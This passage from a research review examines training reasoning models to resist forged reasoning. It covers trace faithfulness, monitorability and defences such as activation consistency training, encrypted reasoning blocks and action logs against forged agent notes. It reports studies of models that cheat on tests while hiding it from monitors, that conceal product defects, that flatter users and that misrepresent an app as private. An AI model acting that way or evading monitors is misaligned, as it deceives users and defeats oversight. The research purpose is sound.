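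These results show that a model can learn to move past unwarranted caution, but not that it writes fewer hesitations. Because AdvChain also trains the model to write the planted hesitation, the model could respond to a request for a bread recipe by writing that the recipe might be dangerous, then give a good answer anyway. Refusal rates would not detect this, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure trace length, doubt expressions or coherence after training.

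### Doubt that replaces a right answer

General hedging would do more harm if it led models to abandon correct reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models thinking budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens and added "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

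Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That threshold is doubtful. They say each count covers all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should fall as the starting budget rises. Instead, the number of right-to-wrong changes rises from 31 to 83. Accuracy also kept improving well past 7,000 tokens.

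Their reading of individual cases is more useful. In 54 of 80 harmful changes, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then wrote that it might have overcounted and settled on 198. In another 16 cases it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text had degraded.

Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a disturbance, where it usually helped. Zhou and colleagues added it when the model was ready to answer, and at long budgets the extra reasoning stopped helping. The same word can therefore be useful or harmful depending on whether the model still has an error to find, so a higher overall rate of doubt after override training would be a poor measure of success.

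Users can also make a model doubt its answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) classifies cases in which models changed their answers under pressure from a user. About a quarter were due to self-doubt, where the model dropped a right answer after simple questioning that gave it no new information. An override-trained model might do this more often if it had learned to distrust whatever came before, or less often if it had learned to stick to its own judgment. No published experiment tests either possibility.

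Doubt expressions are also a poor sign of how well a model judges its own reliability. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with similar models that had no such training. An AI judge labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small models, some of which also handled images. For each behaviour *b*, the researchers calculated:

Lift(*b*) = *P*(correct | *b* present) − *P*(correct | *b* absent)

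Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of traces, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% for other models. But in text-only models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be correct. Traces in which the model corrected itself were 12.4 percentage points more likely to be correct.

Difficult questions cause both more doubt and more errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight Qwen3-4B traces with one another on each of 250 mathematics problems. In the reasoning version of the model, traces that acknowledged uncertainty scored about the same as those that didn't (+0.6 points), while traces with self-correction scored 26.7 points higher than those without it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that researchers should count actual corrections separately from doubt.

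The same study measured whether the confidence expressed in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning. On the MATH-500 problems, it matched in 66.1% of the reasoning models' traces and 67.9% of the other models' traces, so the reasoning models expressed more uncertainty but were not better calibrated. Nyandwi and colleagues also found that well-calibrated traces were far more likely to be correct, but the judge was shown the correct answer and may have treated confident, correct traces as well calibrated. None of these models is known to have had override training, so ordinary reasoning training already comes with much more expressed doubt.

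Training can affect useful and harmful doubt differently. Models often commit to an answer, reconsider and commit to another. DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), divides a trace at these points, then rewards sections that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one.

In the train example, suppose a model first reaches the correct answer, 16:15, then changes it to 16:05. Ordinary reinforcement learning would penalise the entire trace. DASH gives the reasoning up to 16:15 a small positive signal and penalises the reasoning after it. If the model instead changes its answer from 16:05 to 16:15, DASH rewards the reasoning that led to the change.

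Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model in this way. With the better of two underlying algorithms, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 59.45% with DASH and 58.13% without it, though one of the four scores was 2.8 points lower with DASH. In correct traces, the DASH-trained model resolved contradictions about twice as often as the model given standard training (0.92 per trace against 0.47), and it abandoned approaches less often.

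RECAP has no equivalent signal within a trace, so it reinforces pointless doubts in a successful continuation along with the necessary correction. The prompts without forgeries partly discourage needless doubt, because doubt that ruins a good start lowers the reward, but doubt that only lengthens the trace is not penalized. General hedging is therefore a plausible result of this kind of reward, though no measurement yet shows it in ordinary traces.

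### Whether the steps still fit together

A trace can also lose coherence without any increase in doubt. Its steps may contradict each other, use the wrong quantities or fail to lead to the answer. RECAP's stable accuracy in mathematics doesn't rule this out, because models can reach correct answers through invalid traces.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens without override training or any other reinforcement learning. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, each with a correct and minimal trace. Because the quantities needed at every step are known, a program can check each trace for undefined names, wrong inputs, arithmetic errors and a missing final step.

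In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that should use the number of glands per manatee might use the number of manatees instead. The step would be invalid, but a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake because both numbers are 21.

On problems with up to 15 operations, the range used in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy was 58.0%, and 31.6% of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. Some of the right answers were probably luck, since the problems use arithmetic modulo 23 and multiplying by zero can cancel an earlier mistake. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

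Puduppully and colleagues then shuffled 10% of the tokens in the sentences of the training traces. The model trained on these traces scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, about the same as the model trained on clean traces, although none of the traces it produced was valid. Accuracy can therefore stay about the same even when none of a model's traces is formally valid, at least in small models that learn by imitation. With 30% of the tokens shuffled, however, accuracy on those problems fell to 27.8%.

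The figures are a baseline for a test that nobody has yet run on override training. Researchers could take the model trained on clean traces, plant wrong steps in its reasoning and reward only the final answer. They could then count the valid traces it writes on problems with nothing planted, and compare that number with the number from a control model trained without planted steps. The checking program would need a rule for steps the model retracts, or it would mark every stated correction as an error. Until someone runs such a test, the fear that override training makes ordinary traces less coherent is conjecture, and so is Peng and colleagues' more optimistic view that it makes them better connected.

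### Whether a weaker reader can follow them

Even a valid trace may be hard to follow. Human readers and small monitoring models need enough detail to see how one step leads to the next, and repeated doubts can make that detail hard to find. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much a trace helps a weaker model. They gave two small models longer and longer portions of a trace and recorded when the models could solve the problem. The main score is the small models' average accuracy over all portions, so a trace scores well if it becomes useful early.

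They applied this to about 84,000 traces from 12 open models in mathematics, science and legal-admissions logic. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39 that barely changed after adjusting for length. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model had the highest accuracy but ranked 11th on this score. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first on the score.

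Frequent backtracking did not necessarily make a trace less useful. QwQ-32B backtracked more than any other model but came fourth on the main score, while Magistral-Small backtracked less than most and came last. More "waits" after override training would therefore not prove that the traces had become less legible. The extra length could still burden a human reader, which this test doesn't measure.

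Roytburg and colleagues compared models that also differ in size, data and training methods, so their results can't show what any particular training did to legibility. The same test would work on RECAP and its control if it used problems both models solve. If needless hedging had made RECAP's ordinary traces harder to use, a small model would need to read more of each trace to find the answer.

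## Resisting forged reasoning without making traces less informative

Override training may weaken a model's use of its genuine reasoning. Developers can instead train the model's answers to depend more on its traces, though this may make the model easier to mislead. They can also reward traces that reveal more about the model's behaviour. Other options are to keep forged text out of the trace or check the trace's claims against an outside record, but these cover only some of the places where an attacker can plant forged reasoning.

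### Making answers pass through the trace

A prompt can affect an answer through the trace, or directly, because the model can still read the prompt while it writes the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to weaken the direct route during reinforcement learning. They sample outputs, score them and compute advantages as usual, and alter only the step that updates the model's weights. They tried four alterations:

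- Update Mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens during the update, so the model has to draw on the trace to make a rewarded answer more likely.
- Gradient Mask leaves the calculation intact but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen direct connections from prompt to answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens in the trace contribute to the changes in the weights.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt, in a direction chosen to increase the loss, and trains the model to cope.

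The main test used arithmetic problems whose prompts included a guess by a Stanford professor, which was right 75% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model earned a reward for each right answer, so it could score 75% by copying the guess. Under ordinary training, it followed wrong guesses more and more often, while few of its traces mentioned the guess. With any of the four alterations, the guessed number appeared in far more traces. CoT Gradient reduced copying as well as exposing it, since the model also became more accurate when the guess was wrong.

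The mention rate is a loose measure because it counts any trace that contains the guessed number. A model that solves the problem itself will write that number whenever the professor is right. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs, and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. The models kept cheating in every version of the training. After ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed the table. Update Mask, CoT Gradient and FACT made the traces reveal it much more often, but Gradient Mask did not.

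In a third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. The model trained with CoT Gradient did as well as the ordinarily trained model on problems without hints, and it followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed one, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of its traces. The method therefore makes an influence easier to see but does not help the model resist it.

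LIFT, a more direct method from Swaroop and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on traces in which replacing a step with an irrelevant fact made the original answer much less likely. The loss excludes the irrelevant fact, so the model learns to reason onwards from it but not to write it. To protect accuracy, LIFT also attaches the correct answer to some of these disrupted traces. That may partly undermine the method's purpose, since the correct answer then follows reasoning that pointed to a different one.

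For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, LIFT raised the average score for a replaced step from 0.58 to 1.33, and the score for cutting the trace short from 3.47 to 4.66. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 90% for a model fine-tuned only on answers. When Swaroop and colleagues left out the correct answers, the replaced-step score reached 3.14 but accuracy fell to 39%.

### Whether such models are easier to mislead

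If a model relies more on its trace, an attacker who controls the trace might gain more influence over the answer. Jia and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They changed the professor's number either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the model's answers. With *T* for the shift from changing the trace and *P* for the shift from changing the prompt, the score is:

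balance = (*T* − *P*) / (*T* + *P*)

The balance became more negative over ordinary training, which means the prompt mattered increasingly more compared with the trace. It stayed near or above zero with Update Mask, Gradient Mask and CoT Gradient, and improved less consistently with FACT.

A higher balance doesn't prove that forgeries work better. If *T* stays at 0.2 while *P* falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the balance rises from −0.5 to +0.33, yet changing the trace has the same effect as before. The test also changes a single number instead of planting an argument for a different answer.

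LIFT provides clearer evidence of a downside, because its score directly measures how much a planted step disrupts the model. After LIFT, a replaced step made Qwen3-8B's original answer about 3.8 times less likely on average, compared with 1.8 times before. The planted steps were irrelevant facts, so a persuasive forgery might have a different effect. Still, LIFT discards the recoveries that are rewarded in override training, so it is hard to see how a developer could use both on the same kind of text without one undoing the other. The *CRoS* reward for changing answers after planted errors was also associated with slightly less self-correction.

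### Rewarding traces that help others predict the model

A developer can instead reward the model for what a reader learns from its trace. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a user's opinion about the answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, trace and answer from the run with the cue and predicts what the first model answered without the cue.

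If the simulator predicts correctly, the trace becomes a positive example. If not, the first model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. A trace with a false statement that the cue had an influence also misleads the simulator, so a model can't do well by reporting an influence from every cue.

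The training raised a monitor's detection rate for cue influence in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A simulator given only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the traces. The effect also held for cues left out of the training. It was much weaker for cues that argue against an answer. For a large Qwen model, the monitor's score rose from 53% to 57% on those cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Prediction accuracy rose by only about two points for more general variations on a question. The training usually lowered task accuracy by one or two points.

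Longer traces don't explain the improvement. With rewriting, traces averaged 133 words and the score on unfamiliar cues was 81%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting lengthened traces from 137 to 187 words, and the score was about 67%.

The method does not address whether a cue should influence the answer. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. A monitor can now see the flattery in the trace, but the user still gets a flattering answer.

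The same design could cover forged reasoning if the paired runs differed in a planted passage. But it would help little with a model that already resists forgeries. If the answer is nearly always the same with and without the forgery, the simulator can predict it without reading the trace, so the model gets no extra reward for stating a correction instead of making it silently.

### Rewarding information about the output

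Anwar and colleagues use a reward that needs no simulator or cue. For one prompt *x*, the model writes *n* traces *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for trace *i* compares how likely its output is after that trace with how likely the same output is after all the traces on average:

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log ( (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the bracketed term is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If a refusal has a probability of 0.95 after every trace, the bracketed term is zero. The reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals.

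Capping the reward for the top quarter of traces focuses training on the less informative ones. A constraint also keeps the model's outputs after a given trace close to what the starting model would produce after the same trace. Without it, the model could raise its reward by giving traces meanings that no monitor would understand.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor. All figures in the table are percentages except the average trace length.

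| Version | Trace length (tokens) | Programs that cheat | Programs that really work | Cheating flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53 | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for length | 233 | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| No constraint | 359 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

The length control is convincing here, since the monitor missed nearly all the cheating when it read equally long traces from the control. Even with the full method, it still missed more than 60%. In a model that had learned to conceal product defects from customers, a monitor caught 93.1% of deceptive answers, up from 39.5%, while trace length hardly changed. Rewarding length worked about as well as the new objective in one setting, where training for brevity had removed detail from the starting model's traces.

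A model could also raise this reward by copying its final answer into its trace. Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected and had the monitors judge the traces again, and the results barely changed. Traces that contained no copies also kept their advantage.

The results on harmful requests are the most relevant to RECAP. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on StrongREJECT, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting safe and unsafe responses rose from 68.1% to 73.4%, and traces became slightly shorter. The improvement seems to have come from greater consistency between traces and responses, because fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply that the response did not carry out. The traces did not gain causal influence over the responses.

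A RECAP-trained model that refuses regardless of what its trace contains would get almost no reward from this objective on plainly harmful requests, so the objective would discourage the most worrying side effect of override training. But the constraint would keep the model's responses to a given trace close to what they were, so it might preserve the model's insensitivity to the trace along with its resistance to forged reasoning. The experiments did not include an override-trained model, and the outcome is hard to predict.

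The traces also became less useful to readers. On ethical questions, those of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model grew from an average of 33 sentences to 61, while the share of passages that clearly affected the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%.

### Rewarding disclosure of an influence

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models on pairs of prompts with and without an added influence. The influence may be relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform or a motive to deceive. One method fine-tunes a model on traces it wrote while following private instructions to explain the influence. In another, the model writes without those instructions, and a frozen copy that is given them scores each token.

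The third method is reinforcement learning with two judges. One sees only the answer and checks whether it matches the outcome that the influence encourages. The other sees only the trace and checks whether it commits to that outcome and gives the influence as a reason.

| | Trace commits and gives the influence as a reason | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the encouraged outcome | +4 | −2 |
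| Answer does not match | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters on 12 tasks, using three monitors. Average monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, by between 0.01 and 30.52 points out of 100. The main comparison does not control for trace length, so longer traces could account for part of the gain.

They also show that the sensitivity score used by Guan and colleagues is an upper bound on how often a monitor detects answers that the influence caused. The monitor that scored 0.85 in the earlier example could have a true detection rate as low as 0.43, if as many of its flags as possible were on answers that would have occurred anyway. When the score was calculated with this lower bound, 26 of the 27 combinations still improved.

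The reward table would be dangerous if developers applied it unchanged to forged reasoning. A model gets +4 for openly following the influence and nothing for ignoring it, so the training could teach it to obey a forgery and admit it. In one test, the model plays a product manager who is under pressure to market a data-collecting app as private. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote in its trace, "This instruction overrides the ethical implications of the deception." The untrained model also promoted the app as private, but claimed in its trace to refuse. In this example, training improved disclosure without increasing deception, but the disclosure did not prevent the deception.

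### The risk of optimising traces

Training that acts on traces can teach a model to produce text that satisfies a judge while its real reasons stay hidden, as the experiments with penalties on traces showed. Jia and colleagues avoid judging the trace in training by changing how the model learns from its reward. Anwar and colleagues don't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. After accounting for length, they also found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control what appears in its traces. They accept that no training objective can guarantee this, and that the gains might not survive further training or deliberate evasion.

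Hase and Potts rely more on a judge, but they count false confessions against the model and include unfamiliar cues in their tests. Fu and colleagues train with one judge and test with three other monitors. They do not test models instructed to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor.

Avoiding monitor feedback is the strongest of these precautions because it removes an obvious target for deception. Testing with other monitors is weaker protection, because a phrase such as "I chose this because the user suggested it" may persuade several language models for the same superficial reason.

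### Defences that act outside the reasoning

Activation consistency training tries to protect a model without using any reasoning traces. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair each plain harmful request with a disguised version. Both prompts end with the same formatting tokens, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's turn. When the model reads the disguised request, training pushes its internal activity at those tokens towards the original model's activity for the plain request:

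loss = Σ over layers and shared tokens of ‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

Here *h* is the internal activity of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is that of the original model. A similar term for harmless prompts limits unwanted changes. If the training works, the model responds to the disguised request as it would to the plain one.

Attackers trained against each of five defended open reasoning models succeeded with 0% to 33% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 100% against the undefended models. Shah and colleagues then replaced the defended models' reasoning with traces in which the undefended model had decided to comply. All five still refused at least 98% of the time. The researchers infer that the models settle on refusal before they begin to reason.

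This resembles RECAP's result when an attacker forges the whole trace, and it has the same drawback for oversight. The researchers never trained the models to distrust their reasoning, yet the models' refusals no longer depended on that reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to continue the compliant trace, it kept reasoning toward compliance for an average of 342 more tokens before it changed course, and it refused in 95% of cases. A monitor would have predicted the wrong response if it stopped reading early, but it could have seen the change by reading to the end.

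The defence also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that doesn't test for over-refusal, by 2.7 to 7.9 points. A version of the defence against instructions hidden in documents stopped most standard attacks on most of the models. But an attacker trained against it, with eight attempts per example, succeeded on 37% of examples for one model and nearly all for another. Shah and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

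Companies that run models behind an interface can also restrict who writes in the trace. In a support article, Anthropic says its interface returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which developers send back with the next message. For some models, the interface reports an error if anyone has modified the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. Developers can choose to drop the affected blocks, so the model doesn't see that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, this check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The encryption should make it hard for an outsider to write a valid block, and the check stops someone from moving a genuine block into a different conversation.

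Response prefills are another way to insert forged reasoning. Older Anthropic documentation shows that its interface once accepted them. A copy of a *Model Migration Guide* on a public file server indicates that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reject them. An error message in a June 2026 forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, is consistent with the guide. Neither source is on Anthropic's own site, so the evidence for this change is weaker than for the encrypted blocks.

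Because of these restrictions, outside researchers can't plant errors in a closed model's trace, so they lose one of the main tests of how the model uses its reasoning. The restrictions also don't protect open models, because whoever runs the software can insert any text.

An agent's stored notes need different protection. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) consider an attacker who adds notes claiming that the agent has already carried out a safety check, so that the agent skips it. Signing the notes didn't help in their tests. A signature only verifies who wrote a note, and the attacker worked through a plugin with permission to write notes, so the forged notes had valid signatures.

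Their defence keeps a separate log, which only the software that carries out the agent's actions can write. When the agent tries to skip a check, the software looks for a record that the check already ran for that case. If there is none, the check goes ahead. Reworded forgeries succeeded in 295 of 300 trials against GPT-4o without a defence and in none with the log. The agents could still skip checks that had actually run. Looking up a record in a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds.

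In the invoice example, the software would look for a record that someone had verified the supplier's bank details. The model could keep trusting its reasoning, because the payment would no longer depend on the forged claim. But the record would have to identify the account number. Otherwise, the software could accept a check of the supplier's old details as verification of the new ones. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that records can become outdated in this way, and that the log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it.

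The defences leave different entry points open:

| Defence | Forgery inside the trace | Forgery in a message or document | Forgery in an agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency training | Resisted for harmful requests | Weak against adaptive attacks | Untested |
| Encrypted reasoning | Blocked at the company's interface | Open | Open |
| No response prefills | Only response openings blocked | Open | Open |
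| Log of actions | Cannot skip a protected check | Cannot skip a protected check | Cannot skip a protected check |

None of these defences helps when the forgery is a bad argument about mathematics or law in a document the model has to read. The model then has to judge the argument itself, so some training to correct errors will probably remain useful.

### A proposed reward for stated corrections

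RECAP gives a stated correction and a silent one the same reward. The following change is a proposal, and none of the researchers above tested it:

*r* = *s* + *b* × *s* × *c* − *d* × *f*

- *s* is 1 if the final response is right or safe, and 0 otherwise.
- *c* is 1 if the trace identifies the planted flaw and gives a valid reason for rejecting it.
- *f* is 1 if the trace claims to find a flaw in reasoning that is sound.
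- *b* and *d* set the size of the bonus and the penalty.

In the earlier case of the neighbour's flat, one rollout stated its correction, one corrected itself silently and two helped with the break-in. With *b* = 0.5, their rewards change from 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so the advantages are:

- stated correction: (1.5 − 0.625) / 0.65 = +1.35
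- silent correction: (1 − 0.625) / 0.65 = +0.58
- each harmful response: (0 − 0.625) / 0.65 = −0.96

Training would still favour a silent correction over a harmful response, but would favour a stated correction more.

The bonus for stating a correction becomes a problem once the model has learned to recover every time. If two rollouts state their corrections and two don't, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training would then push against silent corrections as hard as it originally pushed against harmful responses. A bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give advantages of +0.25 and −0.25, which would keep the pressure on the trace small.

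The proposal lowers the reward when the trace doesn't account for the answer, an idea it takes from Fu and colleagues. It leaves out their penalty for the opposite mismatch, so a model that names the flaw and then follows the forgery anyway gets 0, the same as a model that follows it silently. A lower reward would teach the model not to mention harm it had noticed.

The obvious way to game the bonus is a ritual disclaimer. The model could write "the reasoning above may be unsafe, so I should reconsider" in every trace. A judge that knows where the forgery is and what is wrong with it can demand a specific objection, but some disclaimers will still pass. If a share *p* of the supplied reasoning is flawed and the judge accepts every disclaimer, the habit pays whenever:

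*b* × *p* > *d* × (1 − *p*)

This assumes that every final response is right. With equal numbers of flawed and sound passages, the penalty has to be larger than the bonus. If only a fifth of the passages are flawed, a penalty just over a quarter of the bonus is enough.

A model could also write a specific and accurate correction that has no effect on its response. To discourage such corrections, developers could delete the correction and give the bonus only if the right response is less likely without it. But this would also reward the model for remaining misled until it writes the correction. An attacker who forged the whole trace and left no room for a correction would then be more likely to succeed. The reward can't fully remove this conflict, so the deletion test is better used as a measurement than as part of training.

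Because the judge reads the trace, the proposal lacks the protection that RECAP gets from scoring only responses. So the judge should assess only the flaw the developers planted, and never reward or punish what the model writes about its own intentions. Separate monitors should check whether other kinds of misbehaviour remain visible.

### Genuine traces as a control group

Penalizing a model for needless doubt requires examples of reasoning known to be sound. Developers could build this control group from the model's own traces on the same kinds of prompts as the forgeries, cut to the same lengths. Models often reach a correct answer through invalid steps, so a program or several independent judges would have to check every step up to the cut.

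The author of a passage must not reveal whether it is sound. Otherwise, the model could earn the full reward by rejecting anything in an unfamiliar style. The training set therefore needs all four combinations:

| Start of the trace | Written by the model | Written by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Continue and use it | Continue and use it |
| Flawed | Name the flaw and correct it | Name the flaw and correct it |

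The penalty should apply when the model reports an error that isn't there. The model already loses the answer reward when it drops a correct conclusion. Short checks that confirm a step should go unpenalized, because readers may find them useful and a general length penalty could remove important detail. The sound starts should supplement the flawed ones, since RECAP and DenoiseRL both did worse with sound starts alone. Most prompts should have no supplied reasoning, so that the model still trains on openings it generates itself.

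Developers should also hold back some correct starts for testing. Kim and colleagues found that models gained less from correct starts after training on failed ones, and this test would show whether the control group prevents that loss.
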